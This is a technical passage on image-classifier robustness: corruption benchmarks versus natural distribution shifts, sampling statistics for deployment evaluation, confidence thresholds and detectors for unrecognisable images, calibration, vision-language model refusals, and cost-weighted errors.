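| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 |
| Video frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Some single corruptions predicted this better than the average of all of them. The correlation was about 0.55 for brightness and colour saturation, and below 0.1 for Gaussian noise. But training on changes in saturation barely helped on video. A network trained this way lost only 1 point of accuracy when the test images had such changes, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but on video it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

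An appendix covers ResNet-50s trained on one or several of the ImageNet-C corruptions. With a few exceptions, these networks were robust only to the corruptions they were trained on. If training on one artificial corruption helps little with another, there is little reason to expect it to help with the unplanned mixtures of corruptions in real photographs.

Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the main exception to the poor results. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories gained 2.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so size alone was not enough. Training on smaller subsets of ImageNet, from a half down to one thirty-second, lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness.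 The researchers suggest, but haven't proved, that the variety or quality of the labels may matter more than the number of images.

The correlation of 0.24 is weaker evidence about damaged photographs than it may seem. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, not noisy or blurred ones, and the people who prepared the video tests removed very blurry frames. There was also little variation to predict, because even the best of the accurate models gained only about 2 points on ImageNetV2. Part of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 may come from a bias in how its makers selected photographs rather than from harder images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis that corrected for this bias and left only 3.6 points of the drop unexplained.

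### Evidence that corruption scores can predict

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R to test whether programmatically altering training images helps with natural shifts. Combining two methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, reduced ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. Taori and colleagues added these models to their comparison and measured effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what a model's clean accuracy predicts. On ImageNet-R, it was 10.2 points for the ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger network trained with both methods, so better clean accuracy doesn't explain the gain. Robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R had a correlation of 0.76 among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training, compared with 0.35 among all the non-standard models.

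The gain didn't carry over to every shift. DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Hendrycks and colleagues also found little benefit on photographs of clothing, or of shopfronts from different places and years. They also collected photographs with real blur, which are more relevant to damaged images. Classifiers ranked in a similar order on these photographs and on the blur tests in ImageNet-C, so artificial blur was a reasonable stand-in for real blur.

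How well corruption scores predict accuracy on real photographs also depends on the choice of corruptions. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) trained a small network on each of 40 corruptions. Two corruptions overlap if training on either one gives much of the robustness to the other that direct training would give. They used these overlaps to sort the corruptions into six groups, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. They then built 1,000 tests with three corruptions from each group, and compared 21 models' loss of accuracy on these tests with their loss on natural shifts.

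| Natural shift | Correlation, balanced tests | Correlation, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Sketches of objects | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| ObjectNet | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Average of five shifts | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The balanced tests predicted accuracy losses on renditions and sketches much better than ImageNet-C did, but predicted losses on ImageNetV2 worse than it did. Their average advantage is small relative to the uncertainty in a study of 21 models. With that many models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.89.

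These correlations are all far above 0.24, largely because Laugros and colleagues measured the raw drop in accuracy, while the other study measured effective robustness. They report that the models had comparable clean accuracy, but the set ranges from ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt, so differences in general ability probably explain some of the agreement. The higher figures are still useful to someone choosing among classifiers, because it doesn't matter to them why one classifier is better.

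Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made a more direct comparison with real bad weather. Their models perform semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of an image, and all of them learned from the same street scenes. The researchers measured the models on artificially corrupted street scenes at severity 3 and on real ones taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. The correlation between average scores was 0.76, but it varied a lot by condition:

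| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The poor result for night is not surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images brighter. The result for fog is more worrying. Artificial frost predicted accuracy in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption named after a condition is not necessarily a good substitute for it. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models on average. That conclusion is too generous for anyone who mainly cares about driving in fog or at night, and the correlations also reflect how accurate the models are in general.

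### Tests with a real camera

ImageNet-ES consists of the studio photographs that Baek and colleagues took of a screen. Its successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, consists of photographs of printed pictures, which depend more on the light in the room than photographs of a screen do (*Measurement Plasticity*, 2025).

Baek and colleagues used ImageNet-ES to check whether models that score higher on ImageNet-C are also more accurate on real camera images. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 in several ways and tested each version on the same 200 categories.

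| Fine-tuning images | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, cropped and flipped | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, with colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half ordinary, half studio photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |

AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy by 6.4 points on ImageNet-C but did not raise it on the camera images in ImageNet-ES. Training on studio photographs added 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES and less than 1 point on ImageNet-C. A developer who chose between these methods by ImageNet-C score would have picked the worse one for this camera.

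The experiment is small, since the fine-tuning used variations of only 1,000 original images. Another result in the same study suggests the opposite. A published ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment reached 61.4% accuracy across the manual camera settings, compared with 50.2% for a standard ResNet-50. However, Baek and colleagues list a larger version of ImageNet as the first model's training data, so the extra images may explain some or all of the difference.

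### Models trained on web images

Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly for networks trained on ImageNet alone. The relationship is much weaker for newer models, which learn from huge web collections. The table uses results from *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* for both studio collections, with the camera on automatic exposure. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP.

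| Model | Training images | Original images | Photographs of a screen | Photographs of prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 86.0% | 32.1% | 17.6% |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet | 91.9% | 60.0% | 30.8% |
| DINOv2-b | Web | 93.6% | 74.5% | 44.5% |
| OpenCLIP-h | Web | 94.9% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| DINOv2-g | Web | 94.7% | 84.3% | 62.8% |

OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g have almost the same accuracy on the original images, but DINOv2-g is 17 points more accurate on the photographs of prints.

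These figures also allow a rough estimate of effective robustness. The study includes seven networks trained only on ImageNet, and a line through their results on the logit scale predicts an accuracy on the prints of about 42% for OpenCLIP-h and 41% for DINOv2-g. The effective robustness of these two models is therefore about 3 and 22 points, respectively. Seven networks make a poor baseline, and one of them, EfficientNet-B3, is 10 points above the line, so only the result for DINOv2-g clearly stands out. Some models trained on web images have high effective robustness on camera images, but such training doesn't guarantee it.

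Corruption scores may have predicted part of this. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a DINOv2 classifier lost less accuracy than a CLIP classifier under each of six artificial corruptions of ImageNet images. But that agreement covers only two model families, far too few to estimate a correlation.

*Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) describes a method that adjusts CLIP during use by learning from unlabelled images as they arrive. The researchers tested it on artificial corruptions and on natural shifts, where it beat the strongest competing method by 0.7 points on ImageNetV2, 1.1 on ImageNet-R and 1.7 on sketches. A method that works on corruptions can therefore also help on natural shifts, though the margins are small and the comparison doesn't separate effective robustness from general accuracy.

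For natural shifts, as for artificial corruptions, it is hard to rule out that a model does well because it trained on similar images. Taori and colleagues found effective robustness of up to 29.1 points among models trained on extra data when they tested them on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and sculptures, but they couldn't tell how many such images the extra data contained.

Even a test with a real camera can't establish how accurate a classifier will be in use, because it covers one arrangement of camera, light and subject, which may differ from the one in deployment. ResNet-50's accuracy was 32.1% on photographs of a screen and 17.6% on photographs of prints, although both collections used ImageNet pictures and automatic exposure. Camera settings also affect accuracy. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* describes a system that takes several pictures at different settings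 and keeps the one on which the classifier is most confident. On the prints, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 43.3% and DINOv2-g's to 82.9% without retraining.

### Collecting a labelled sample from deployment

Developers should test the classifier on a random sample of the images it actually receives, drawn from different times, places, devices and users in proportion to actual use. People who can't see the classifier's predictions should label the images, and the developer should use none of the images for training. Corruption tests are still useful before any such images exist, and for finding which kinds of damage cause errors.

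The size of the sample depends on how precise the answer has to be. If a classifier labels a share p of n images correctly, the approximate 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose the classifier labels 340 of 400 images correctly, so p is 0.85. Then p(1 − p) is 0.1275, and dividing by 400 gives 0.00032. The square root is 0.0179, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.035. Accuracy in deployment is therefore probably between 81.5% and 88.5%.

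Solving for n gives the sample size for a chosen margin of error m:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

| Margin of error | Images needed if accuracy is near 50% | Images needed if accuracy is near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 139 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 385 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 865 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 |

The 50% column is the safe choice when the accuracy is unknown. About 400 images are enough to detect a serious problem, and about 1,100 give a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

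The formula fails when there are very few errors. If a classifier makes no errors on 100 images, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. Taori and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval in their plots, which is calculated from the exact probability of each number of errors. For no errors on 100 images, this interval runs from 0 to 3.6%.

A sample large enough to measure overall accuracy may be far too small to measure accuracy on corrupted images. If 5% of deployment images are corrupted, a sample of 400 contains about 20 corrupted images. If the classifier labels 10 of those correctly, its accuracy on corrupted images is 50%, give or take 22 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 385 corrupted images, which requires a random sample of about 7,700.

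It usually takes less work to sort a large random sample into clean and corrupted images, then label all the corrupted ones and only some of the clean ones. The developer must then combine the two error rates with the formula for deployment error, using the share of corrupted images in the original random sample. Averaging over the labelled images would give the wrong error rate, because corrupted images are overrepresented among them. For the earlier classifier A, a labelled set with equal numbers of clean and corrupted images gives an error rate of 29%, but the true rate is 10.1% when 5% of the images in deployment are corrupted.

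The best way to compare two classifiers is to run both on the same images and count the images that only one gets right. Suppose that on 1,000 images the old classifier alone is right on 60 and the new one alone is right on 90. The new classifier is 3 points more accurate, and the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(60 + 90) / 1,000, or 2.4 points, so the improvement is probably real. If each classifier had its own sample of 1,000 images and they scored 82% and 85%, the margin would be 3.3 points, and the difference could easily be chance.

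These calculations assume that the images are independent. A thousand frames from 20 videos aren't, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing and the classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong. Taking one frame from each of several hundred videos gives a much better estimate. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator should calculate the margin of error from the variation between videos, not between frames.

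## Handling images in which nothing can be recognised

When an image shows nothing recognisable, such as a black frame from a covered lens or static from a faulty sensor, the best a classifier can do is return no label, and improving its accuracy does not help.

### Why the classifier still gives a confident answer

Softmax always divides 100% among the listed labels, and the result depends only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 10, 5 and 5 give the top label a confidence of 98.7%, and so do scores of 1, −4 and −4. Even if low scores for every label indicated that the image contains no known object, the confidences would not show it. Training also rewards the classifier only for telling the labels apart. For example, if stripes separate zebras from horses, a striped pattern with no animal in it can raise the score for "zebra".

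In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result for networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose that a classifier takes a single number x, and that its training inputs lie between −1 and 1, with dogs above zero and cats below. It has learned these scores:

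score(dog) = 2 × max(0, x), score(cat) = 2 × max(0, −x)

| x | Score for dog | Score for cat | Confidence in "dog" | Confidence with scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 62% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | over 99.9999% | 99.995% |

The classifier's confidence is highest at x = 10, where it had no training data. The last column applies temperature scaling, a common correction that divides every score by the same constant. This lowers the confidence at each point, but confidence still approaches 100% as x grows.

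The general proof uses the same idea. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each score then changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others grows without limit. This happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two labels have the same slopes in that region.

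Pixel values can't grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested classifiers on noise, including one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise until this classifier's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of about 8. When they moved the values back into the valid range, confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images. On unscaled, smoothed noise, the classifier's average confidence was 82.5%, compared with 94.9% on ordinary test photographs.

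### Fooling images

A fooling image is built to get a confident label from a classifier although people recognise nothing in it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made such images for AlexNet by changing pictures at random and keeping the changes that raised the network's confidence in a chosen label. When the program changed pixels separately, the results looked like static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence over the 1,000 labels was 21.6%, although 45 labels reached 99%. When a formula generated regular patterns instead, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for natural photographs.

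AlexNet is now very old, and these images came from a deliberate search. The experiment shows that such confident errors exist, but not how often a camera would cause them. Later results for accidental images are more encouraging. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested newer ImageNet classifiers on plain black, white and grey images, which a broken or covered camera might produce. Each classifier's confidence threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary images. The three networks whose results are given in detail rejected all of these plain images, but one of them accepted 60.5% of the images in another simple synthetic test.

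### Calibration on corrupted images

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions:

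ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85%, and the other 400 have an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 55%. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish correct predictions from errors.

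In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured calibration on 16 types of corruption, each at five severities. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity increased. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet images, in percentage points. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

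| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling, set on clean images | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but much less well on badly corrupted ones. The ensemble did best. On CIFAR-10, five networks gave most of the benefit, though they take five times as much computing as one.

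More recent work has improved the corrections without removing the problem. *TrustMix* (2026) describes a method that also needs only clean images for setup. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C and similar tests, it had the lowest ECE or was statistically tied for the lowest, but it was not consistently best on another measure of the predicted probabilities. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that ECE rose steeply with severity in a test of 16 image encoders on satellite data, and that the best-calibrated encoder under cloud was only average under motion blur. A developer therefore can't assume that the classifier with the best calibration on clean images will also have the best calibration on corrupted ones.

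### Confidence in vision-language models

Vision-language models can say that they can't see anything, but often don't. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) tested five small models on photographs with increasingly thick artificial fog. The models had to identify the object in a red box from four options. At a visibility of about 2 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B was right 25% of the time, no better than chance, but its average confidence was 81%. The ImageNet-C fog test would not have revealed this failure, because even its highest severity corresponds to a visibility of about 55 metres, at which all five models were nearly as accurate as on clear images.

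The researchers also replaced the photographs with a uniform grey image and added a fifth option for refusing, worded either as "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or as "I don't know".

| Model | Confidence without the option | Refusals, "too unclear" | Refusals, "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 82% | 85% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84% | 100% | 99% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 69% | 100% | 99% |
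| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 38% | 100% | 100% |

Giving the models a "too unclear" option worked much better than relying on their confidence, but SmolVLM2 also chose that option for 96% of clear photographs. Refusals also depended on the form of the question. When asked whether the box contained a particular object, the other four models nearly always answered "no" for the grey image and refused at most 3% of the time.

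Refusals also replaced correct answers. At a visibility of 15.6 metres, Qwen3-VL-4B named the object correctly in 74% of the images when it could not refuse, but refused on 64% when it could. These add up to 138%, so a refusal must have replaced a correct answer on at least 38% of the images. Lucky guesses among the four answer choices probably explain no more than about 9 of those 38 percentage points.

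Larger models have had similar problems. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. Newer models have since replaced these, and a missing image differs from a black one, but the test is easy to repeat on any current model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), it raised six of eight models' confidence to nearly 100% at every level of corruption.

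### Setting a confidence threshold

The simplest way to make a classifier reject images is to accept only answers above a confidence threshold. This requires no retraining, but to choose the threshold, the developer needs a labelled sample that includes corrupted and unrecognisable images.

Classifier A from the earlier example has an error rate of 8% on clean images and 50% on corrupted ones. Suppose it receives 950 clean images, 50 corrupted ones and 40 that show nothing recognisable. The table gives invented but plausible numbers of accepted answers at two thresholds.

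| Images | No threshold | Threshold 60% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, labelled correctly | 874 | 839 | 743 |
| Clean, labelled wrongly | 76 | 46 | 19 |
| Corrupted, labelled correctly | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Corrupted, labelled wrongly | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Nothing recognisable | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Error rate of accepted answers | 13.6% | 7.1% | 2.9% |

The 90% threshold rejects 39 of the 40 unrecognisable images, and the error rate of the accepted answers looks excellent. But it also rejects 20 of the 25 corrupted images that the classifier had labelled correctly, along with 131 correctly labelled clean images. Someone who mostly takes photographs in dim light would get very few answers. Which threshold is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal.

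A classifier whose refusal threshold was set on clean images can refuse corrupted images far more often than the developer intended. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) gives results for a method that returns every label whose score passes a threshold, so an empty list amounts to a refusal. With thresholds set on clean images, the list was empty for 6.3% of ImageNet-C images with moderate changes in brightness and for 75.7% of those with the strongest change in contrast. Some of these refusals were probably right, since the classifier may have had no good answer.

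Thresholds can also fail to reject noise. For Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary photographs also accepted 82% of the noise images.

### Adding a separate detector

A separate detector scores each image by how closely it resembles the training images and rejects those below a threshold. Many detectors use the features that the classifier computes before its final layer. The Mahalanobis method, for example, measures how far an image's features are from the average for each label, allowing for how much the features normally vary. This requires access to the classifier's internal features and to the training images.

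Such detectors can do well on difficult photographs but fail on very simple images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, of the combinations they tested, the Mahalanobis method with one vision transformer was best at rejecting photographs of unlisted objects. It also rejected every black, white and grey image, but the same method with the ConvNeXt network accepted all of those plain images. A developer should therefore test the exact combination of classifier and detector, including on black frames and noise.

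The test images also need checking. Bitterwolf and colleagues examined 400 images from each of several collections that researchers had assumed contained no ImageNet objects. In one collection, 59.5% of the images did contain such an object, so the tests penalised classifiers for recognising it.

A more basic problem is deciding what the detector should reject. A noisy photograph of a dog may be an off-distribution input, but "dog" is still the correct label. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proposed that a detector should both reject images with unfamiliar content and keep familiar content in an unfamiliar style or condition. Many detectors do this badly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) set each detector to reject 75% of images with no ImageNet object, then counted the correctly classified images it also rejected. On ImageNet-C, modern detectors rejected significantly more of these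 than a plain confidence threshold did.

A detector that rejects every noisy photograph would pass a test on pure noise, but users would never see the classifier's answers for those photographs, so any improvement in its accuracy on corrupted images would be useless. The developer should therefore report both the share of unrecognisable images that the detector accepts and the share of correctly classified corrupted images that it rejects. People who haven't seen the classifier's predictions should decide which images are recognisable.

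### Training the classifier to refuse

Another option is to add a "none of these" label and train the classifier on examples of it. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with fooling images. Adding 9,000 of them under a new label reduced an ImageNet classifier's median confidence on the next set of fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The method didn't work for a classifier of handwritten digits. After 15 rounds of retraining, the search still found new images that the classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

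Nguyen and colleagues gave the retrained ImageNet classifier 70 pictures that people had selected because they looked like real objects. The pictures were made by the same kind of formula as the unrecognisable images used in retraining, and the classifier put 45 of them under the new label. The researchers counted these as correct, since the label stood for images made in that way. But for someone who wants to reject only unrecognisable images, the result suggests that the classifier may learn to reject a style of image, including pictures that people can recognise.

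Outlier exposure adds no label. It trains the classifier to spread its confidence evenly when none of its labels applies, and the developer then sets a confidence threshold. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) gives the general form, in which w sets the weight of the outliers:

total loss = loss on labelled images + w × loss on outliers

Hein and colleagues used noise images as the outliers and trained on equal numbers of noise and ordinary images. In a second version, they altered each noise image during training to maximise the classifier's confidence on it. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, which cannot fall below 10% because there are ten labels.

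| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, which has other categories | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on noise solved the problem for similar noise without raising the error rate on ordinary photographs, which stayed at about 9%. It did not help with photographs of objects the classifier wasn't trained to recognise, so the outliers used in training have to resemble the images it should reject. A developer would also need to check whether the classifier became less confident on noisy photographs of objects it was trained to recognise, because these tests don't show that.

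A similar method works on vision-language models. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each training question with the right image, a black image and two wrong images, and trained the models to decline when the image was black or wrong. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the rate of unsupported answers to black or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, and the models stopped giving such answers to black images entirely. But four runs on the same model, differing only in their random starting point, produced versions that wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions with valid images. Developers using this method should measure wrongful refusals after every training run, on damaged photographs as well as clear ones.

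## Deciding which errors matter

Some errors do far more harm than others, so the classifier with the fewest errors isn't always the best choice. Before deciding whether errors on noisy images justify retraining, a developer needs at least a rough idea of how much harm each kind of error does.

### Weighting errors by cost

The expected cost of errors per image is a sum over the kinds of image that the classifier receives:

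expected cost = Σ (frequency × error rate × cost per error)

This is the formula for deployment error with a cost added to each term. The costs can be in money, hours of work or any other unit, as long as they all use the same one.

Suppose a wildlife camera takes 10,000 pictures, and 2% of them are noisy because there was very little light. The classifier mislabels 4% of the ordinary pictures and 40% of the noisy ones. Most errors on ordinary pictures confuse two common kinds of deer, and a volunteer can fix them quickly. The noisy pictures are the most likely to show a rare cat that hunts at night, so the table gives each error on them a weight of 10, compared with 1 for an error on an ordinary picture.

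| Pictures | Number | Errors | Share of errors | Cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 392 | 83% | 392 | 33% |
| Noisy | 200 | 80 | 17% | 800 | 67% |

The noisy pictures cause 17% of the errors but 67% of the cost.

The factor of ten is a guess, and how bad each kind of error is will usually be the hardest number to estimate. Working out where the answer would change often helps. Here the two kinds of picture contribute equally if a noisy error is 392 / 80 = 4.9 times as bad as an ordinary one. The developer then only has to judge whether missing the cat is more or less than about five times as bad as confusing two deer, which is much easier than choosing an exact figure.

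The same method applies to deciding whether to retrain. Suppose retraining would lower the error rate on noisy pictures from 40% to 20% but raise it on ordinary ones from 4% to 4.5%. The classifier would then make 441 errors on ordinary pictures and 40 on noisy ones. The total number of errors would rise slightly, from 472 to 481, but if each noisy error counts as ten ordinary ones, the weighted total would fall from 1,192 to 841. Retraining adds 49 ordinary errors and removes 40 noisy ones, so it is worthwhile if a noisy error is more than about 1.2 times as bad as an ordinary one.

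### Grading errors by the labels involved

Errors on the same kind of image can also differ in seriousness. ImageNet's 1,000 labels include more than 100 dog breeds. Few users would mind if a classifier confused two similar terriers, but calling a dog a car is a much worse mistake.

Suppose two classifiers label the same 1,000 photographs. Classifier C makes 95 errors between breeds of dog and 5 between dogs and cars. Classifier D makes 40 errors between breeds and 20 between dogs and cars. If we give each breed error a severity of 1 and each error between a dog and a car a severity of 20, the total severity is 195 for C and 440 for D. D has a lower error rate than C (6% compared with 10%), but the total severity of its errors is more than twice as high.

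With 1,000 labels there are almost a million possible confusions, too many to rate one by one. One shortcut uses WordNet, the database from which ImageNet takes its labels. WordNet arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so the seriousness of an error can depend on how far up one has to go to find a category that includes both labels. Confusing two breeds of terrier is then less serious than confusing a dog with a car, which share only a very general category. The first ImageNet competition, in 2010, used a score of this kind alongside the plain error rate.

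A label hierarchy measures how similar two things are, which is only a rough guide to the harm from confusing them. An edible mushroom and a poisonous one may be close relatives, but mistaking the poisonous one for the edible one is dangerous, and much worse than the reverse. It is better to use the hierarchy for most pairs of labels and set the penalties for the few dangerous confusions by hand.

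Corruption can change which labels a classifier confuses as well as how often it errs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from an ImageNet classifier trained on noisy images. The classifier recognised a space shuttle in a very noisy picture with 99% confidence. After JPEG compression, which barely changed how the picture looked, it labelled the shuttle a submarine with 52% confidence. On all images with noise of this strength, compression lowered its accuracy from 57% to 10%. One example doesn't show how common such serious confusions are, so a developer should count them separately for clean and corrupted images.

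The severity of each error can also change which label the program should return. Suppose the wildlife classifier gives a picture a 20% chance of showing the rare cat and an 80% chance of showing only bushes. If missing the cat counts as a loss of 10 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, answering "bushes" has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and answering "cat" has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. With these losses, the program should answer "cat" whenever the probability of a cat is above 1/11, about 9%. This rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, and calibration tends to get worse on corrupted images, so the developer should check the rule on a labelled sample of night pictures.

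### The case for ignoring unrealistic noise

Many corruption tests include damage that a given camera will almost never produce, such as strong random static over the whole picture. Developers have good reason to give errors on such images low priority.

Pictures with strong static are rare in use. Suppose strong static affects one picture in 100,000, the classifier mislabels 90% of those pictures, and each error does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one. For the wildlife camera, this would add about 0.2% to the harm from errors on ordinary pictures, so even a perfect method for handling static would barely reduce the total.

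People also fail on badly damaged images. If a person couldn't identify the animal either, using a person instead of the classifier would not prevent the error, and the only remedies are to refuse to answer or take another picture. This argument was weaker in 2019, when Ford and colleagues described classifiers as distinctly worse than people on images with Gaussian noise. In the later tests on LAION-C, the best models matched or beat people on artificial distortions, so a person would have avoided fewer of the remaining errors.

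Finally, many errors can be corrected afterwards. If the wildlife project keeps its pictures, a biologist who finds a mislabelled cat can correct the record and add the picture to the next training set. But someone has to notice the error while it can still be undone. If the program deletes every picture labelled "empty" to save storage, nobody can recover the cats it missed.

This argument is convincing for a project that keeps its pictures, but it depends on how the images arise and what people do with the labels. It also leaves out what we can learn about the classifier from its errors on noise.

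### What errors on noise reveal about nearby errors

Ford and colleagues found that a classifier's error rate on noisy copies of an image helps predict how small an adversarial perturbation of the original could make the classifier fail. They measure the size of a perturbation as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the pixel values of the original and perturbed images.

Suppose the classifier labels a clean image correctly. Let μ be the share of many noisy copies of that image that the classifier gets wrong, where each copy has new Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. Suppose also that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it would be between two labels of the simple classifier with one weight per pixel.

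Noise pushes the image in many directions at once, but only movement straight towards the boundary can carry it across. The amount of noise in that one direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If the boundary is at distance d, the classifier fails whenever this amount is greater than d. The probability of that is

μ = Φ(−d / σ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Solving for the distance gives

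d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore at distance 0.23.

The noise is usually much longer than this, because it changes every pixel value. For an image with n values, the typical length of the noise is σ√n. Ford and colleagues give the first two rows of the table, and the same formula gives the third.

| Image | Number of values | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error |
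|---|---|---|---|
| Three values only | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 32×32 pixels, in colour | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| 224×224 pixels, in colour | 150,528 | 39 | 0.23 |

In the largest image, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23, about 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Random noise moves the image far, but mostly in directions that don't affect its classification, whereas a computed change can go straight to the decision boundary. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over all the pixel values would alter each by 0.0006, less than a sixth of one step in an image file with 256 brightness levels.

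The formula also shows that lowering the error rate on noise moves the boundary away very slowly. If μ fell from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the boundary would only roughly double, from 0.23 to 0.48.

#### Where the linear picture holds and fails

The boundaries of real networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still works. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a classifier got 1% of the noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest error by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. For most images and several classifiers, the distance to this error was close to the formula's prediction.

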